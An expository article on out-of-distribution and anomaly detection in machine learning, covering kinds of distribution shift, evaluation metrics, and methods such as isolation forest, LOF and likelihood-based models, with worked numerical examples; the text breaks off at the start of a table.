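# Out-of-Distribution Detection and the Role of Prior Exposure in Recognising Noise and Anomalies

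## What counts as an anomaly, and how detectors are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to tell whether an input to a trained machine-learning system comes from the same source as the system's training data. Anomaly detection is older and broader. It looks for observations that differ markedly from what is normal for a dataset, whether or not the source has changed. Banks run anomaly detectors on card payments, manufacturers on pictures of their products, and network administrators on traffic. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) traces formal definitions of "discordant observations" back to the nineteenth century. Work on neural networks is more recent. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed flagging inputs for which a classifier's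 highest class probability is low, and hundreds of papers have followed.

A detector needs a reference to compare an input with. The reference may be a store of earlier examples, a model fitted to them, the other inputs in the same batch, or a written rule. Whether a learned system needs similar, earlier data to recognise a noisy, missing or duplicated input depends on what "similar" and "earlier" mean, and researchers use both ideas in several senses.

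### A classifier of cats and dogs

A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs might be trained on 20,000 correctly labelled photographs. The distribution is the source of those photographs, treated as a rule that makes some pictures likely (a tabby on a sofa), some rare (a hairless cat in a jumper) and others nearly impossible. Inputs from that source are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD). In practice, we have only a sample from the distribution, such as these 20,000 photographs.

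The program uses a neural network to turn each picture into a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, called features, which are the network's internal description of the picture. A last layer turns the features into one raw score per class, called a logit. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. For example, logits of 4 for cat and 1 for dog become probabilities of about 95% for cat and 5% for dog.

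Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier is given three odd pictures: an aeroplane, a badly blurred cat, and a blank frame from a faulty camera. It has only two labels, and their probabilities must add up to one, so it labels all three pictures as cats or dogs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the aeroplane example to explain that the classifier may even be confident in its label, if the picture happens to contain features that separate cats from dogs. The network was trained only to make that distinction, and an aeroplane can fall far from the boundary between the two classes.

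### Kinds of shift

Semantic shift is a change in what the inputs are, typically the arrival of a class absent from training. The aeroplane is an example, since neither label would be right. Covariate shift is a change in how the inputs look while the correct labels stay the same, as with the blurred cat. Li and colleagues also give the examples of added noise, a move from handwritten to typed characters, and a move from natural images to cartoons. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) expresses the distinction in symbols, with X for the input and Y for the label. Covariate shift changes only the probabilities P(X), while semantic shift changes both P(Y) and P(X), because new classes bring new images.

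The blank frame fits neither description well. It contains no cat or dog, which suggests semantic shift. But if the camera failed while pointed at a cat, the frame could equally count as a picture of a cat under extreme covariate shift.

Most research on OOD detection concentrates on semantic shift, and Yang and colleagues accordingly read "distribution" as the distribution of labels for most tasks. On that reading the blurred cat is ID even if it came from a camera that contributed nothing to the training data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark covering 40 detection methods, take the same line: a blurry dog stays in-distribution because a classifier should still call it a dog. (Whether a detector ought to flag covariate shift too is in dispute.)

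Zhang and colleagues also offer a formal definition, having found none in earlier work. A new distribution is OOD relative to a reference distribution if, for any fraction δ below one, some region holds more than δ of the new distribution's probability and a vanishingly small amount of the reference's. This means that nearly all samples from the new distribution fall where the reference distribution produces almost none. The regions consist of input-label pairs, so a car labelled "car" counts as OOD for a dataset of animals. The definition is stricter than requiring only that data come from a different source, because different sources can overlap.

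Researchers also grade OOD inputs as near or far, but their definitions differ. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey, uses "near OOD" for unseen classes that are semantically similar to the training classes, and "far OOD" for datasets with substantially different content or domain. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, separates them by type of shift. Its near-OOD datasets differ from the training data only in their classes, while its far-OOD datasets also look obviously different. For the cat-and-dog classifier, a photograph of a fox is near under both definitions. The aeroplane is far in meaning, but if its photograph comes from the same collection as the cats and dogs, only the class has changed, so it is near under the 2022 definition.

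### Anomalies, outliers, novelties and open sets

Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality", and they make this exact with a density, the probability per unit of volume around an input. If p⁺ is the density of normal data, the anomalies are all inputs x with

p⁺(x) ≤ τ,

where the cut-off τ is low enough that normal data rarely fall below it. The definition comes with an assumption: the region above the cut-off is small, so that normal data cluster together while anomalies may lie anywhere.

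The formula does not require an anomaly to come from a different source. A cat of a very rare breed is an anomaly among cats but is still in-distribution (ID), which is why Li and colleagues separate anomaly detection from OOD detection. Conversely, a computer-generated cat comes from a different source than photographs of cats but may not be an anomaly among them.

Some authors distinguish between anomalies, outliers and novelties. Ruff and colleagues illustrate the terms with cats as the normal class. A dog would be an anomaly in the narrow sense, because a different process produced it. A LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, would be an outlier, and a newly bred kind of cat would be a novelty, a sign that what counts as normal has changed. Ruff and colleagues then drop the distinction because the methods for finding all three are essentially the same.

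They do keep the distinction between sensory anomalies, such as a cut in the weave of a carpet, and semantic ones, such as a dog among cats. The distinction matters because how similar two images are depends on how they are described. In one of their illustrations, a white cat is closer to a dog, pixel by pixel, than to the other cats, so a detector that compared raw pixels would match it with the wrong animal.

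Some anomalies can't be recognised from a single input alone. A contextual anomaly is abnormal only for its time or place, so the reference for what is normal has to include the date or location. Ruff and colleagues, writing in 2021, gave the example of a one-dollar Apple share price, which might have been normal before 1997 but would be anomalous in 2021. Similarly, a mean daily temperature below freezing is normal in the Antarctic but anomalous in the Amazon. In a group anomaly, each member may be normal by itself but the set is anomalous, as with an unusual run of values in a time series.

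Yang and colleagues distinguish the neighbouring tasks by their set-up. Novelty detection flags test inputs that belong to none of the training classes, but doesn't classify the rest. If the training classes are cats and dogs, a novelty detector flags an aeroplane without telling cats from dogs. Researchers in this area tend to treat the flagged inputs as material for later learning, whereas anomaly detection more often aims to find faults and fraud. Open-set recognition must also tell the cats from the dogs. On their account, OOD detection for classifiers is the same problem as open-set recognition, but usually benchmarked differently. Open-set benchmarks split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, while OOD benchmarks treat one dataset as ID and use others as OOD. Outlier detection has no separate training stage. The detector receives all the pictures at once and picks out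 those that differ from the majority.

These borders are conventions, and researchers draw them differently. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, restrict open-set recognition to new classes within the same domain. They also treat misclassification detection as a separate task, which involves finding wrong answers on ID data, such as an ordinary cat labelled a dog.

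Vision-language models have again changed how these problems are divided. The usual example is CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text, which measures how well a picture matches a phrase. A user can create a classifier by typing "cat" and "dog", without supplying any photographs. That user would want a picture of an aeroplane flagged, but CLIP's pretraining data may well have included thousands of aeroplanes, so "unlike the training data" no longer works as a definition of OOD. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that OOD detection and anomaly detection are the two demanding problems left. Its 2024 preprint defines an OOD input for such models as one that belongs to none of the class names the user provides. In that preprint, Miyai and colleagues report finding no papers on open-set recognition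 with these models at the top venues by June 2024, and they treat that field as absorbed into OOD detection. Work on outlier detection and semantic novelties had also dwindled, the latter partly because scores on the common one-class tests had reached about 99%. Anomaly detection in industrial inspection kept its old definition, because someone decides in advance what a normal part looks like.

### From a score to a detector

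Nearly all detectors use a scoring function and a threshold. The scoring function gives each input a number, here higher for more unusual inputs, and the detector flags the input if its score reaches the threshold and accepts it otherwise. Suppose a detector attached to the cat-and-dog classifier gives seven pictures these invented scores. The blurred cat counts as ID, following the majority convention.

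| Picture | Status | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | ID | 0.05 |
| Clear dog | ID | 0.10 |
| Fox | OOD | 0.20 |
| Dog in deep shade | ID | 0.30 |
| Aeroplane | OOD | 0.40 |
| Blurred cat | ID | 0.60 |
| Blank frame | OOD | 0.80 |

No threshold classifies all seven images correctly. At 0.35, the detector correctly flags the aeroplane and the blank frame, but it misses the fox and wrongly flags the blurred cat. Raising the threshold to 0.70 removes the false alarm, but the detector then misses the aeroplane too.

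AUROC measures the ordering of the scores, so it needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, and it can be calculated by counting pairs, with a tie counting as half. Three OOD pictures and four ID pictures make twelve pairs. The fox scores higher than two of the ID pictures, the aeroplane higher than three, and the blank frame higher than all four. That is nine pairs out of twelve, an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a curve that plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold changes.

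The figure depends on which images are in the test. Without the blurred cat, the count becomes eight pairs out of nine, or 0.89, even though the detector and its scores are the same. Zhang and colleagues run their ImageNet tests both with and without such altered images. The version with them, called full-spectrum, counts corrupted and restyled pictures of the training classes as ID, and it was a significant challenge for all the current approaches they tried.

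FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With only four ID pictures, the threshold has to accept all of them, so it must be just above 0.60. It then also accepts the fox and the aeroplane, two of the three OOD pictures, which gives an FPR95 of 67%. Papers differ on which class counts as positive, so their figures may not be comparable. In anomaly detection, Yang and colleagues treat normal inputs as positive, which matches this definition. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their similarly named measure is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the seven pictures, this is two out of four, or 50%. AUROC is the same under both conventions, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out.

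AUROC can be used to test whether near OOD inputs are harder to detect than far ones. For ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline scored 0.76 on near inputs and 0.85 on far ones in tests by Zhang and colleagues. But Zhang and colleagues had found near and far hard to define by meaning with so many classes, so they grouped the OOD datasets by how well detectors did on them, which partly explains the gap. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they grouped the datasets by content, and the baseline scored higher on near inputs (0.80) than on far ones (0.78). Similarity as people judge it is therefore an unreliable guide to which inputs a given detector will miss.

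### When anomalies are rare

AUROC and FPR95 do not account for how common anomalies are, and in practice anomalies are often very rare. Suppose a detector receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are anomalies. It catches 90 of the anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,900 inputs, which is 4,995. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms, fewer than 2%, are real. Yet any detector with these detection and false-alarm rates has an AUROC between 0.855 and 0.995.

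Accuracy is no better a guide. This detector is right on about 95% of inputs, but one that never flagged anything would be right on 99.9%. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn against accuracy for this reason, and add that AUROC is not ideal when the two classes differ greatly in frequency. They therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are real and recall is the share of anomalies caught. Their baseline had an AUROC of 0.95 in two tests, but its precision-recall area was 0.97 in one and 0.60 in the other. The first test was to detect photographs of scenes among CIFAR-10 images, and two thirds of the inputs were OOD. The second was to detect product reviews among film reviews, and only 11% were OOD.

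A detector needs a much lower false-alarm rate when only one input in a thousand is an anomaly. The detector in the worked example would have to cut the share of normal inputs it wrongly flags from 5% to about 0.09% for even half of its alarms to be real, while still catching 90 anomalies.

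## The argument that recognising an anomaly requires earlier data

The claim that a learned system needs earlier data to recognise an anomaly amounts to a short argument:

1. An anomaly is a departure from what is expected.
2. A learned system's expectations come from its data.
3. So a learned system can recognise an anomaly only by comparing it with similar earlier data.

An expectation here is anything an input can match or fail to match, such as a stored average or a fitted density, and it need not be psychological. Frank (2024) comes close to stating the whole argument in *Circuit design in biology and machine learning. II. Anomaly detection*, writing that a circuit that detects anomalies "must learn an internal model of the typical pattern" and that any departure from the model triggers a warning. Frank is an evolutionary biologist interested in circuits small enough to fit in a living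 cell, and his are among the simplest devices to which the argument applies.

### A baseline that follows the input

Frank begins with a receptor that has a fixed set point. Its response is lowest at a standard input level, u*, and rises as the input moves away from that level in either direction. In the adaptive version, u* follows the input u:

du*/dt = λ(u − u*).

This makes u* a moving average that gives most weight to recent inputs, and λ controls how fast older inputs lose their weight. A related circuit computes the ratio u/u*, which is 1 when the input equals its recent average.

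Suppose the input has been 100 for a long time, λ is 1 per minute, and the circuit raises an alarm when the ratio goes above 1.2 or below 0.8. The input then jumps to 150 and stays there. After t minutes,

u* = 150 − 50e^(−t).

The ratio is 1.5 at the jump, 1.14 after one minute and 1.02 after three. The alarm stops after about 42 seconds, when u* passes 125. If the input drops back to 100 ten minutes later, the ratio falls to 0.67 and the circuit raises an alarm at a level that used to be normal. If the input had instead climbed steadily from 100 to 150 over ten minutes, u* would have trailed it by no more than 5, and the alarm would not have sounded.

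For this circuit, "earlier data" means the last few minutes of input, reduced to a single number. The circuit needs no earlier anomalies, because the first jump it receives is enough to set off the alarm. In Frank's simulation, the input fluctuated around 10,000 and occasionally jumped by 5% in either direction, and the receptor's response spiked at the jumps.

The receptor with a fixed set point fits the argument less well, because the cell keeps no record of its past inputs. Frank regards natural selection as a type of learning algorithm. On that view, the set point does come from earlier data, but those data reached the cell's ancestors rather than the cell.

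### Rules and contradictions

Some defects break a rule. The thirteen digits of a book's ISBN, multiplied alternately by 1 and 3, must add up to a multiple of 10. A single mistyped digit always breaks this rule, so a program can catch the error in the first ISBN it receives. Other defects are contradictions within one input. If the items on an invoice add up to 90 but the stated total is 100, a program can find the mismatch by adding the items, without seeing any other invoice. Such defects don't have to be rare, since a wrong total would still be wrong if half of all invoices had one.

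A defender of the argument can reply that a rule is also an expectation. The defender then keeps the definition of an anomaly but must give up the claim that expectations come from data, because a programmer supplied the rule.

The importance of this concession depends on how often people can write the rule down. Ruff and colleagues note that people sometimes know the law of normal behaviour in advance, as with certain laws of physics, or set it themselves, as with legal rules. In most applications, such as recognising photographs of cats, the underlying process is too complex to state as a formula like the ISBN rule, so people have to estimate the law from data.

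### Expectations that come from the design

Even in a system that learns from data, what counts as anomalous depends partly on the designer's choices. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a shorter description and then reconstructs the input from it. As Frank explains, an autoencoder built for typical inputs reconstructs them well but often distorts inputs that lack the same patterns, so the reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score. The network learns these patterns from data, but the designer chooses the training objective and how short the description must be. If the description could be as long as the input, the network might learn to copy everything, and the error would be small for anomalies too.

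A detector's assumptions about anomalies also come from its design. Ruff and colleagues point out that some well-known methods implicitly treat anomalies as equally likely to occur anywhere in the space of possible inputs, which a training set of normal examples can't confirm. *Image Anomalies* (Ehret, Davy and colleagues, 2018) analyses about 50 methods for finding anomalies in images and concludes that every one makes a structural assumption about the normal background. A detector's expectations therefore come only partly from data, and two detectors can give different results on the same data.

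### Five kinds of reference

The argument's conclusion is also ambiguous, because "similar earlier data" could mean similar normal data or similar anomalies. A detector may also compare an input with something other than earlier data, such as the current batch, the rest of the same input, or a built-in rule. Frank's running baseline uses earlier normal data, and the ISBN check uses a built-in rule.

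Labelled examples of earlier attacks can help a detector by showing which features separate attacks from normal traffic. Frank describes such a detector for NSL-KDD, a benchmark of network connections labelled as normal or as attacks. It scores each chosen feature of a connection, such as the amount of data sent, as 0 or 1 depending on a cut-off, and adds these scores to get the anomaly score. The AUROC was 0.93 with 22 features and still 0.92 with only four of the best. But new types of attack might not show up in those features. Ruff and colleagues say that known anomalies can improve detection significantly, yet rarely represent all anomalies, because anything that is not normal counts as one.

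#### The current batch

*Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) introduced an anomaly detection algorithm that needs neither labels nor an earlier set of normal examples. The algorithm builds a tree by picking a feature at random, cutting the data at a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum, and repeating this on each part until every point is alone. Averaged over many trees, anomalies tend to take fewer cuts to isolate because they have few other points near them. The implementation in Weka, a machine-learning toolkit, builds 100 trees by default, each from 256 points.

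Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived the exact expected depth for data with one feature. If the values in increasing order are x₁ to xₙ, the expected depth of xᵢ is

Σⱼ₌₂ⁱ (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xᵢ − xⱼ₋₁) + Σⱼ₌ᵢ₊₁ⁿ (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xⱼ − xᵢ).

For the value 10 in the set 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the formula gives a depth of 1/9 + 1/8 + 1/7 + 6/6, or about 1.38 cuts. The depth is low because the first cut has a two-in-three chance of falling between 4 and 10.

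Local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) defines a point's local density as one divided by its average distance to its k nearest neighbours. To smooth out chance variation, it counts the distance to each neighbour as at least that neighbour's distance to its own k-th nearest point. A point's LOF is its neighbours' average density divided by its own density. With k = 2, the average distance is 6.5 for the value 10 and 1.5 for each of the others, so the LOF of 10 is 6.5/1.5, or 4.33.

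| Value | Expected depth in isolation forest | LOF with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.36 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 4.33 |

The comparison with neighbours matters when some normal data are more spread out than others. Breunig and colleagues give the example of a loose cluster of 400 points, a tight cluster of 100, and a stray point just outside the tight one. If the stray point is closer to the tight cluster than points in the loose cluster are to each other, no single distance cut-off can flag it without also flagging many normal points. Its LOF is still high, because its neighbours are packed closely together.

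The two methods give the same result for the value 10, but they don't agree on every batch. In the batch 1, 2, 3, 6, 9, 10 and 11, isolation forest ranks 1 and 11 as more unusual than 6, which is alone in the middle, because their expected depth is 2.69 and that of 6 is 2.90. LOF with k = 2 ranks 6 as the most unusual, with a score of 2.00. Zheng and colleagues prove that the gap isolation forest needs around a central anomaly grows with the number of normal points, at least for data with one feature. Isolation forest's bias towards anomalies at the edges comes from the algorithm, since both methods receive the same seven numbers.

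Methods that use the batch as a reference usually assume that most of it is normal. *AnomalyDINO* (2024) makes this assumption explicit for images. One version of the method has no normal reference images and compares each small patch of a test image with patches from all the other test images. It still relies on earlier data, because DINOv2, a network pretrained on a large collection of images, supplies the features that describe each patch. This prior exposure is to broad pretraining data rather than normal examples of the product under inspection.

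#### The rest of the same input

Davy, Ehret and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing Anomaly Detection in Images to Detection in Noise*, assume that anything that repeats in an image is normal. For each 8-by-8-pixel patch, their method finds the 16 most similar patches elsewhere in the image and averages them, giving the closest matches the most weight. It excludes patches that overlap the one being compared, since an anomaly might otherwise match part of itself. Subtracting the original image from the one rebuilt from these averages leaves a residual that should contain only noise and anomalies. The method then flags residual values too extreme to be noise, with a threshold set to allow fewer than 0.01 false alarms per image on average.

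Davy and colleagues detected a tumour in a mammogram at a level where noise alone would produce 10⁻¹² false alarms, compared with 0.15 for an earlier method. They had no database of test images, so they used a small collection of pictures, mostly from earlier papers. Still, the version of their method that works directly on pixels uses no training images. Ehret and colleagues likewise found that, for the great majority of the methods they considered, one image contains enough samples to learn a model of its background.

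*VAAS* (2025), a method for detecting manipulated photographs, also has a component that compares patches within one image. It scores each patch as one minus its average similarity to the neighbouring patches. But a neural network produces the patch descriptions, so training on earlier images can influence which patches count as similar.

### A system with no history

A hypothetical system has just been switched on. It has no training data and no rules about what its inputs should contain, but it can compare the parts of an input and store what it receives.

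The new system's first input is a page of random letters. Someone who has read English for years would recognise it as gibberish. Without earlier data, the system has no basis for treating the page as more unusual than a page of English or any other language. It could find that the letters contain no repeated pattern, for example by trying to compress them, but a lack of pattern is a fault only in data that should have a pattern. An encrypted file is supposed to look random. Davy and colleagues built this limit into their detector, which is designed to find nothing in an image of pure white noise and found nothing in their test.

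The next example is a blank page. Its parts are all alike, so comparing them reveals no anomaly. The system can measure that the page is blank, but calling its contents missing implies that something should have been there. Frank compares this to the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog does nothing in the night. The silence is a clue only because Holmes would have expected the dog to bark. For the blank page, the expectation could come from a batch, since one blank page among 99 printed ones would stand out, or from a rule that every page must carry a signature.

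Finally, the system receives a letter and then a second copy of it. It can recognise the copy by an exact comparison with the first letter, without knowing what letters are normally like. The first letter is earlier data, but if both copies arrive in the same batch, even that is unnecessary. (Learning to recognise repetition in general, across inputs of any kind, is a harder task.)

Whether the copy is a fault depends on what was copied, since a duplicate payment order may do harm where a duplicate newsletter would not. In some detectors, copies even count as evidence of normality. In LOF, a point with at least k exact duplicates can have an infinite local density, whereas an outlier has a low density relative to its neighbours. Breunig and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that there are no duplicates, and suggest counting only distinct points as neighbours when there are.

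### Three versions of the claim

A system without earlier data can therefore measure randomness, blankness and repetition, but it needs something else to classify any of them as a fault. The claim that recognising an anomaly requires earlier data can be read in a strong, moderate or weak sense, depending on what else the system needs.

In the strong version of the argument, a learned system can recognise an anomaly only if its earlier data included similar anomalies, so it could not recognise noise or a blank page without earlier examples of each. Frank's running baseline is a counterexample, because it has had only normal data and still catches a new kind of anomaly. The strong version could still be true of harder cases, such as OOD inputs that closely resemble the training data.

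The moderate version of the argument holds that recognising an anomaly requires earlier normal data similar to the input, but no earlier anomalies. A detector that worked as well using only the current batch or the input itself would be evidence against it. Davy and colleagues' detector does this for small, odd details in images with a repetitive background. It could not detect that a clear photograph of an aeroplane is anomalous for a classifier of cats and dogs, because the photograph contains no evidence that it should have shown an animal.

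The weak version of the argument is that recognising an anomaly requires some reference. Earlier data, such as pretraining data, can provide one, but so can the current batch, the rest of the input or a built-in rule. This claim is close to true by definition, since any function that gives two inputs different scores already contains some standard for telling them apart. It does rule out the idea that an input can be anomalous regardless of the standard.

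## Noise and improbable inputs

Noise is the part of a record that carries no information about the thing recorded, such as grain in a photograph taken in poor light or an annotator's mistaken label. A system that classifies a patternless page as noise relies on the assumption that a proper page would have a pattern. Some methods have that assumption built in, while others estimate from data which inputs are probable and treat improbable ones as suspect.

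### Cues that need no earlier examples

A string of bits is incompressible if no shorter description reproduces it. Nearly all strings are close to incompressible, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ descriptions shorter than n − k bits, and each description produces only one string. A compressor can therefore shorten fewer than one string in 2ᵏ by more than k bits, or fewer than one in 1,024 by more than 10 bits. A record of fair coin tosses will almost certainly not shrink, whereas an uncompressed photograph usually shrinks a lot. So a detector can run a compression program on an input and treat a failure to shrink as a sign of noise, without any earlier examples.

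This compression test assumes that clean data would shrink, but an encrypted file would not. The result also depends on which regularities the compressor can detect. The test would class the binary digits of π as noise because ordinary compression software cannot shrink them, although a short program can print them. The reference here is a rule that the designer built into the compressor.

Images offer a more specific cue, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, while the noise in one pixel is often independent of the noise in the next. *Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2017) uses this cue to clean up a single noisy image. It starts with an untrained convolutional network, whose layers combine each pixel with its neighbours, and adjusts the weights until the output matches the image. The network reproduces smooth regions and repeated textures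 well before it reproduces the noise, so stopping early gives a cleaner picture. The method needs no other images, but someone has to decide when to stop, because the network eventually reproduces the noise too.

*Noise2Void* (Krull, Buchholz and Jug, 2018) trains a network to predict each pixel from the pixels around it, with the pixel itself hidden. Suppose the recorded value of pixel i is xᵢ = sᵢ + nᵢ, where sᵢ is the signal and nᵢ is noise that averages zero. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of xᵢ given the neighbours:

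E[xᵢ | neighbours] = E[sᵢ | neighbours] + E[nᵢ | neighbours] = E[sᵢ | neighbours].

The noise term disappears because the neighbours carry no information about the noise in pixel i. A network trained only on noisy pixels therefore learns to predict the signal. Without the hiding step, it could copy each pixel, noise included.

In a row of pixels with values 100, 101, 180, 103 and 104, the method would predict about 102 for the middle pixel from its neighbours and treat most of the remaining 78 as noise. This is correct if the pixel is faulty but wrong if it shows a star. The method makes the opposite mistake with stripes from a faulty sensor, which the network keeps as signal because neighbouring pixels help to predict them. Neither method needs clean examples, but both assume that signal is regular and noise is not.

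### Noise that averages out

A network can average a wrong label with the labels of similar examples, even though the label has no neighbouring pixels to check it against. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that learned to align satellite photographs with maps of building outlines, although its training maps were badly aligned. The researchers trained a network, used it to realign the training maps, and repeated this for three rounds. On an area that people had aligned by hand, the median error fell from 18 pixels to 3.5, which the researchers consider about the best possible for the task. To test whether a few perfectly aligned maps explained this success, they added more noise to the maps and trained again, and the results were about as good.

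In the simplest case, the same input x appears n times in the training data, each time with a label y + εᵢ, where y is the true label and the errors εᵢ are independent, average zero and have standard deviation σ. The network must give all n copies the same output, and the output with the smallest squared error is the average of the n labels. The typical error of that average is σ/√n, so with 100 copies a typical error of 18 pixels would shrink to 1.8.

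Exact copies are rare in real data, so Charpiat and colleagues define how similar two inputs are to a particular network. If a training step that changes the output for x also changes the output for x′, the network treats them as similar. For a network f with one output, they measure this as

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′) / (‖∇f(x)‖ ‖∇f(x′)‖),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights. A value of 1 means that small changes to the weights affect both outputs alike. At 0, a training step for one input leaves the other's output almost unchanged.

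Averaging over N training examples multiplies the noise by a factor between 1/√N, if the network treats them all as identical, and 1, if it treats none of them as similar. The estimated factor for the alignment network was 0.02, the same as for averaging over 2,500 identical examples. Most of the remaining error came from variation in the network's output across similar inputs. Its output for an input differed from its average output over similar inputs by 4.4 pixels on average, close to the median error in the last round.

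The √n effect supports the claim that a network needs similar examples to handle noise, since it has nothing to average an isolated example with. The network can memorise whatever label such an example has, according to Charpiat and colleagues' analysis. The similar examples can all be noisy, but their errors must be independent and average to zero. If every map were shifted ten metres north, the average would be too.

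Averaging improves the network's outputs without identifying which labels are wrong. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025) uses an unnormalised version of the same similarity measure to find and correct bad labels. It applies the measure to the loss, which depends on the label, instead of the output. Charpiat and colleagues had left the loss out, arguing that label noise makes its gradients point in random directions by the end of training.

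### Low density as a warning sign

The classic approach is to flag improbable inputs. Christopher Bishop proposed such a rule in 1994. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) describes the rule as flagging low-density inputs, as in Ruff and colleagues' definition of an anomaly, but with the density estimated from the training data. A user might set the density threshold so that inputs with densities above it account for 95% of the probability. For a standard normal distribution, that threshold is about 0.058, and the rule flags values beyond ±1.96.

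Neural networks later made it practical to estimate densities for images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether Bishop's rule works with them. Most of their analysis concerns flows, which are networks that transform an image x into a list of numbers z = f(x) by reversible steps. The numbers in z follow a simple distribution, usually a normal one, so the density of the image is

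log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

The researchers trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and tested it on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They also trained another Glow model on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and tested it on MNIST (handwritten digits). They report −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density.

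| Training data | Test images | Bits per pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images of one constant colour | 0.589 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |

In each case the unfamiliar images had the higher density. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value between photographs and house numbers is about 3,300 bits per image. A typical house-number image therefore had about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical photograph, and Bishop's rule would not flag most house-number images.

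Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders, ranked the images the same way. Averaging five separately trained copies of Glow made almost no difference. The effect was not symmetric, since a Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 a higher density.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by the spread of the data. Suppose a model is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ², fitted correctly to its training data, and other data have the same mean but variance s². The average log density of the other data is higher by

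(σ² − s²)/(2σ²).

This difference is positive whenever the other data are less spread out, and it is largest when they don't vary at all, as with constant images. For images, the researchers approximate it with a similar formula that uses the full covariances. House-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but a smaller variance in all three colour channels. Summed over the pixels, the variance in the first channel is 49.6 for house numbers and 61.9 for CIFAR-10. The researchers call the approximation crude and derive it only for a simplified flow whose stretching term is constant. But it also predicts that fading an image towards mid-grey raises its density, as happened in their test.

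The formula suggests that the rule would detect random noise added to a photograph, because noise increases the variance and so lowers the density. Blurring the photograph or replacing it with a blank frame reduces the variance and may raise the density above that of a good picture, so the rule could miss these faults.

### Typicality and compressed size

A distribution's density can be highest in a region where samples almost never fall. In D dimensions, a standard normal distribution has its highest density at the origin. The squared length of a random point is a sum of D squares that each average 1, so the length is close to √D. For D = 3,072, √D is 55.4, and nearly all points lie in a thin shell between 53 and 58 from the origin. The density at the origin is e^(D/2), or about 10⁶⁶⁷, times the density on the shell, but the region near the origin is so small that samples practically never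 fall there.

In 2019 Nalisnick and three co-authors proposed using this fact for detection, and Le Lan and Dinh describe the method. A typicality test accepts an input if its log density is close to the average log density of the distribution. For a single input, the condition is

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε,

where H is the entropy, the average value of −log p(x), and ε is a tolerance. For the standard normal distribution, −log p(x) − H works out as (‖x‖² − D)/2. The test therefore accepts points near the shell and flags points much further in or out. In principle it can catch a blank image because its density is too high.

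Li and colleagues object that what counts as typical depends on the quantity chosen. They compare a point's length with the average of its coordinates. The origin has an atypical length of 0, but its average of 0 is typical. A point whose coordinates are all 1 has a typical length of exactly √D, but its average is highly atypical. Across random points, the average coordinate has a standard deviation of only 1/√D, or 0.018 for D = 3,072, so an average of 1 is about 55 standard deviations from the expected value of 0. The training distribution doesn't determine which quantity a detector should use.

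Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues proposed a different correction in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (2019). Simple images tend to get high densities whatever the model's training data, so they subtract a measure of complexity:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x).

Here L(x) is the image's size in bits after compression by a general-purpose compressor such as PNG, and a higher S means a more unusual image. A compressor that reduces an image to L(x) bits implicitly gives it a probability p₀(x) of about 2^(−L(x)). So S(x) is log₂(p₀(x)/p(x)), which compares how well a general model and the trained model fit the image.

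The table applies the correction to the Glow results, with invented compressed sizes.

| Images | −log₂ p(x) per pixel value | Compressed size per pixel value | S |
|---|---|---|---|
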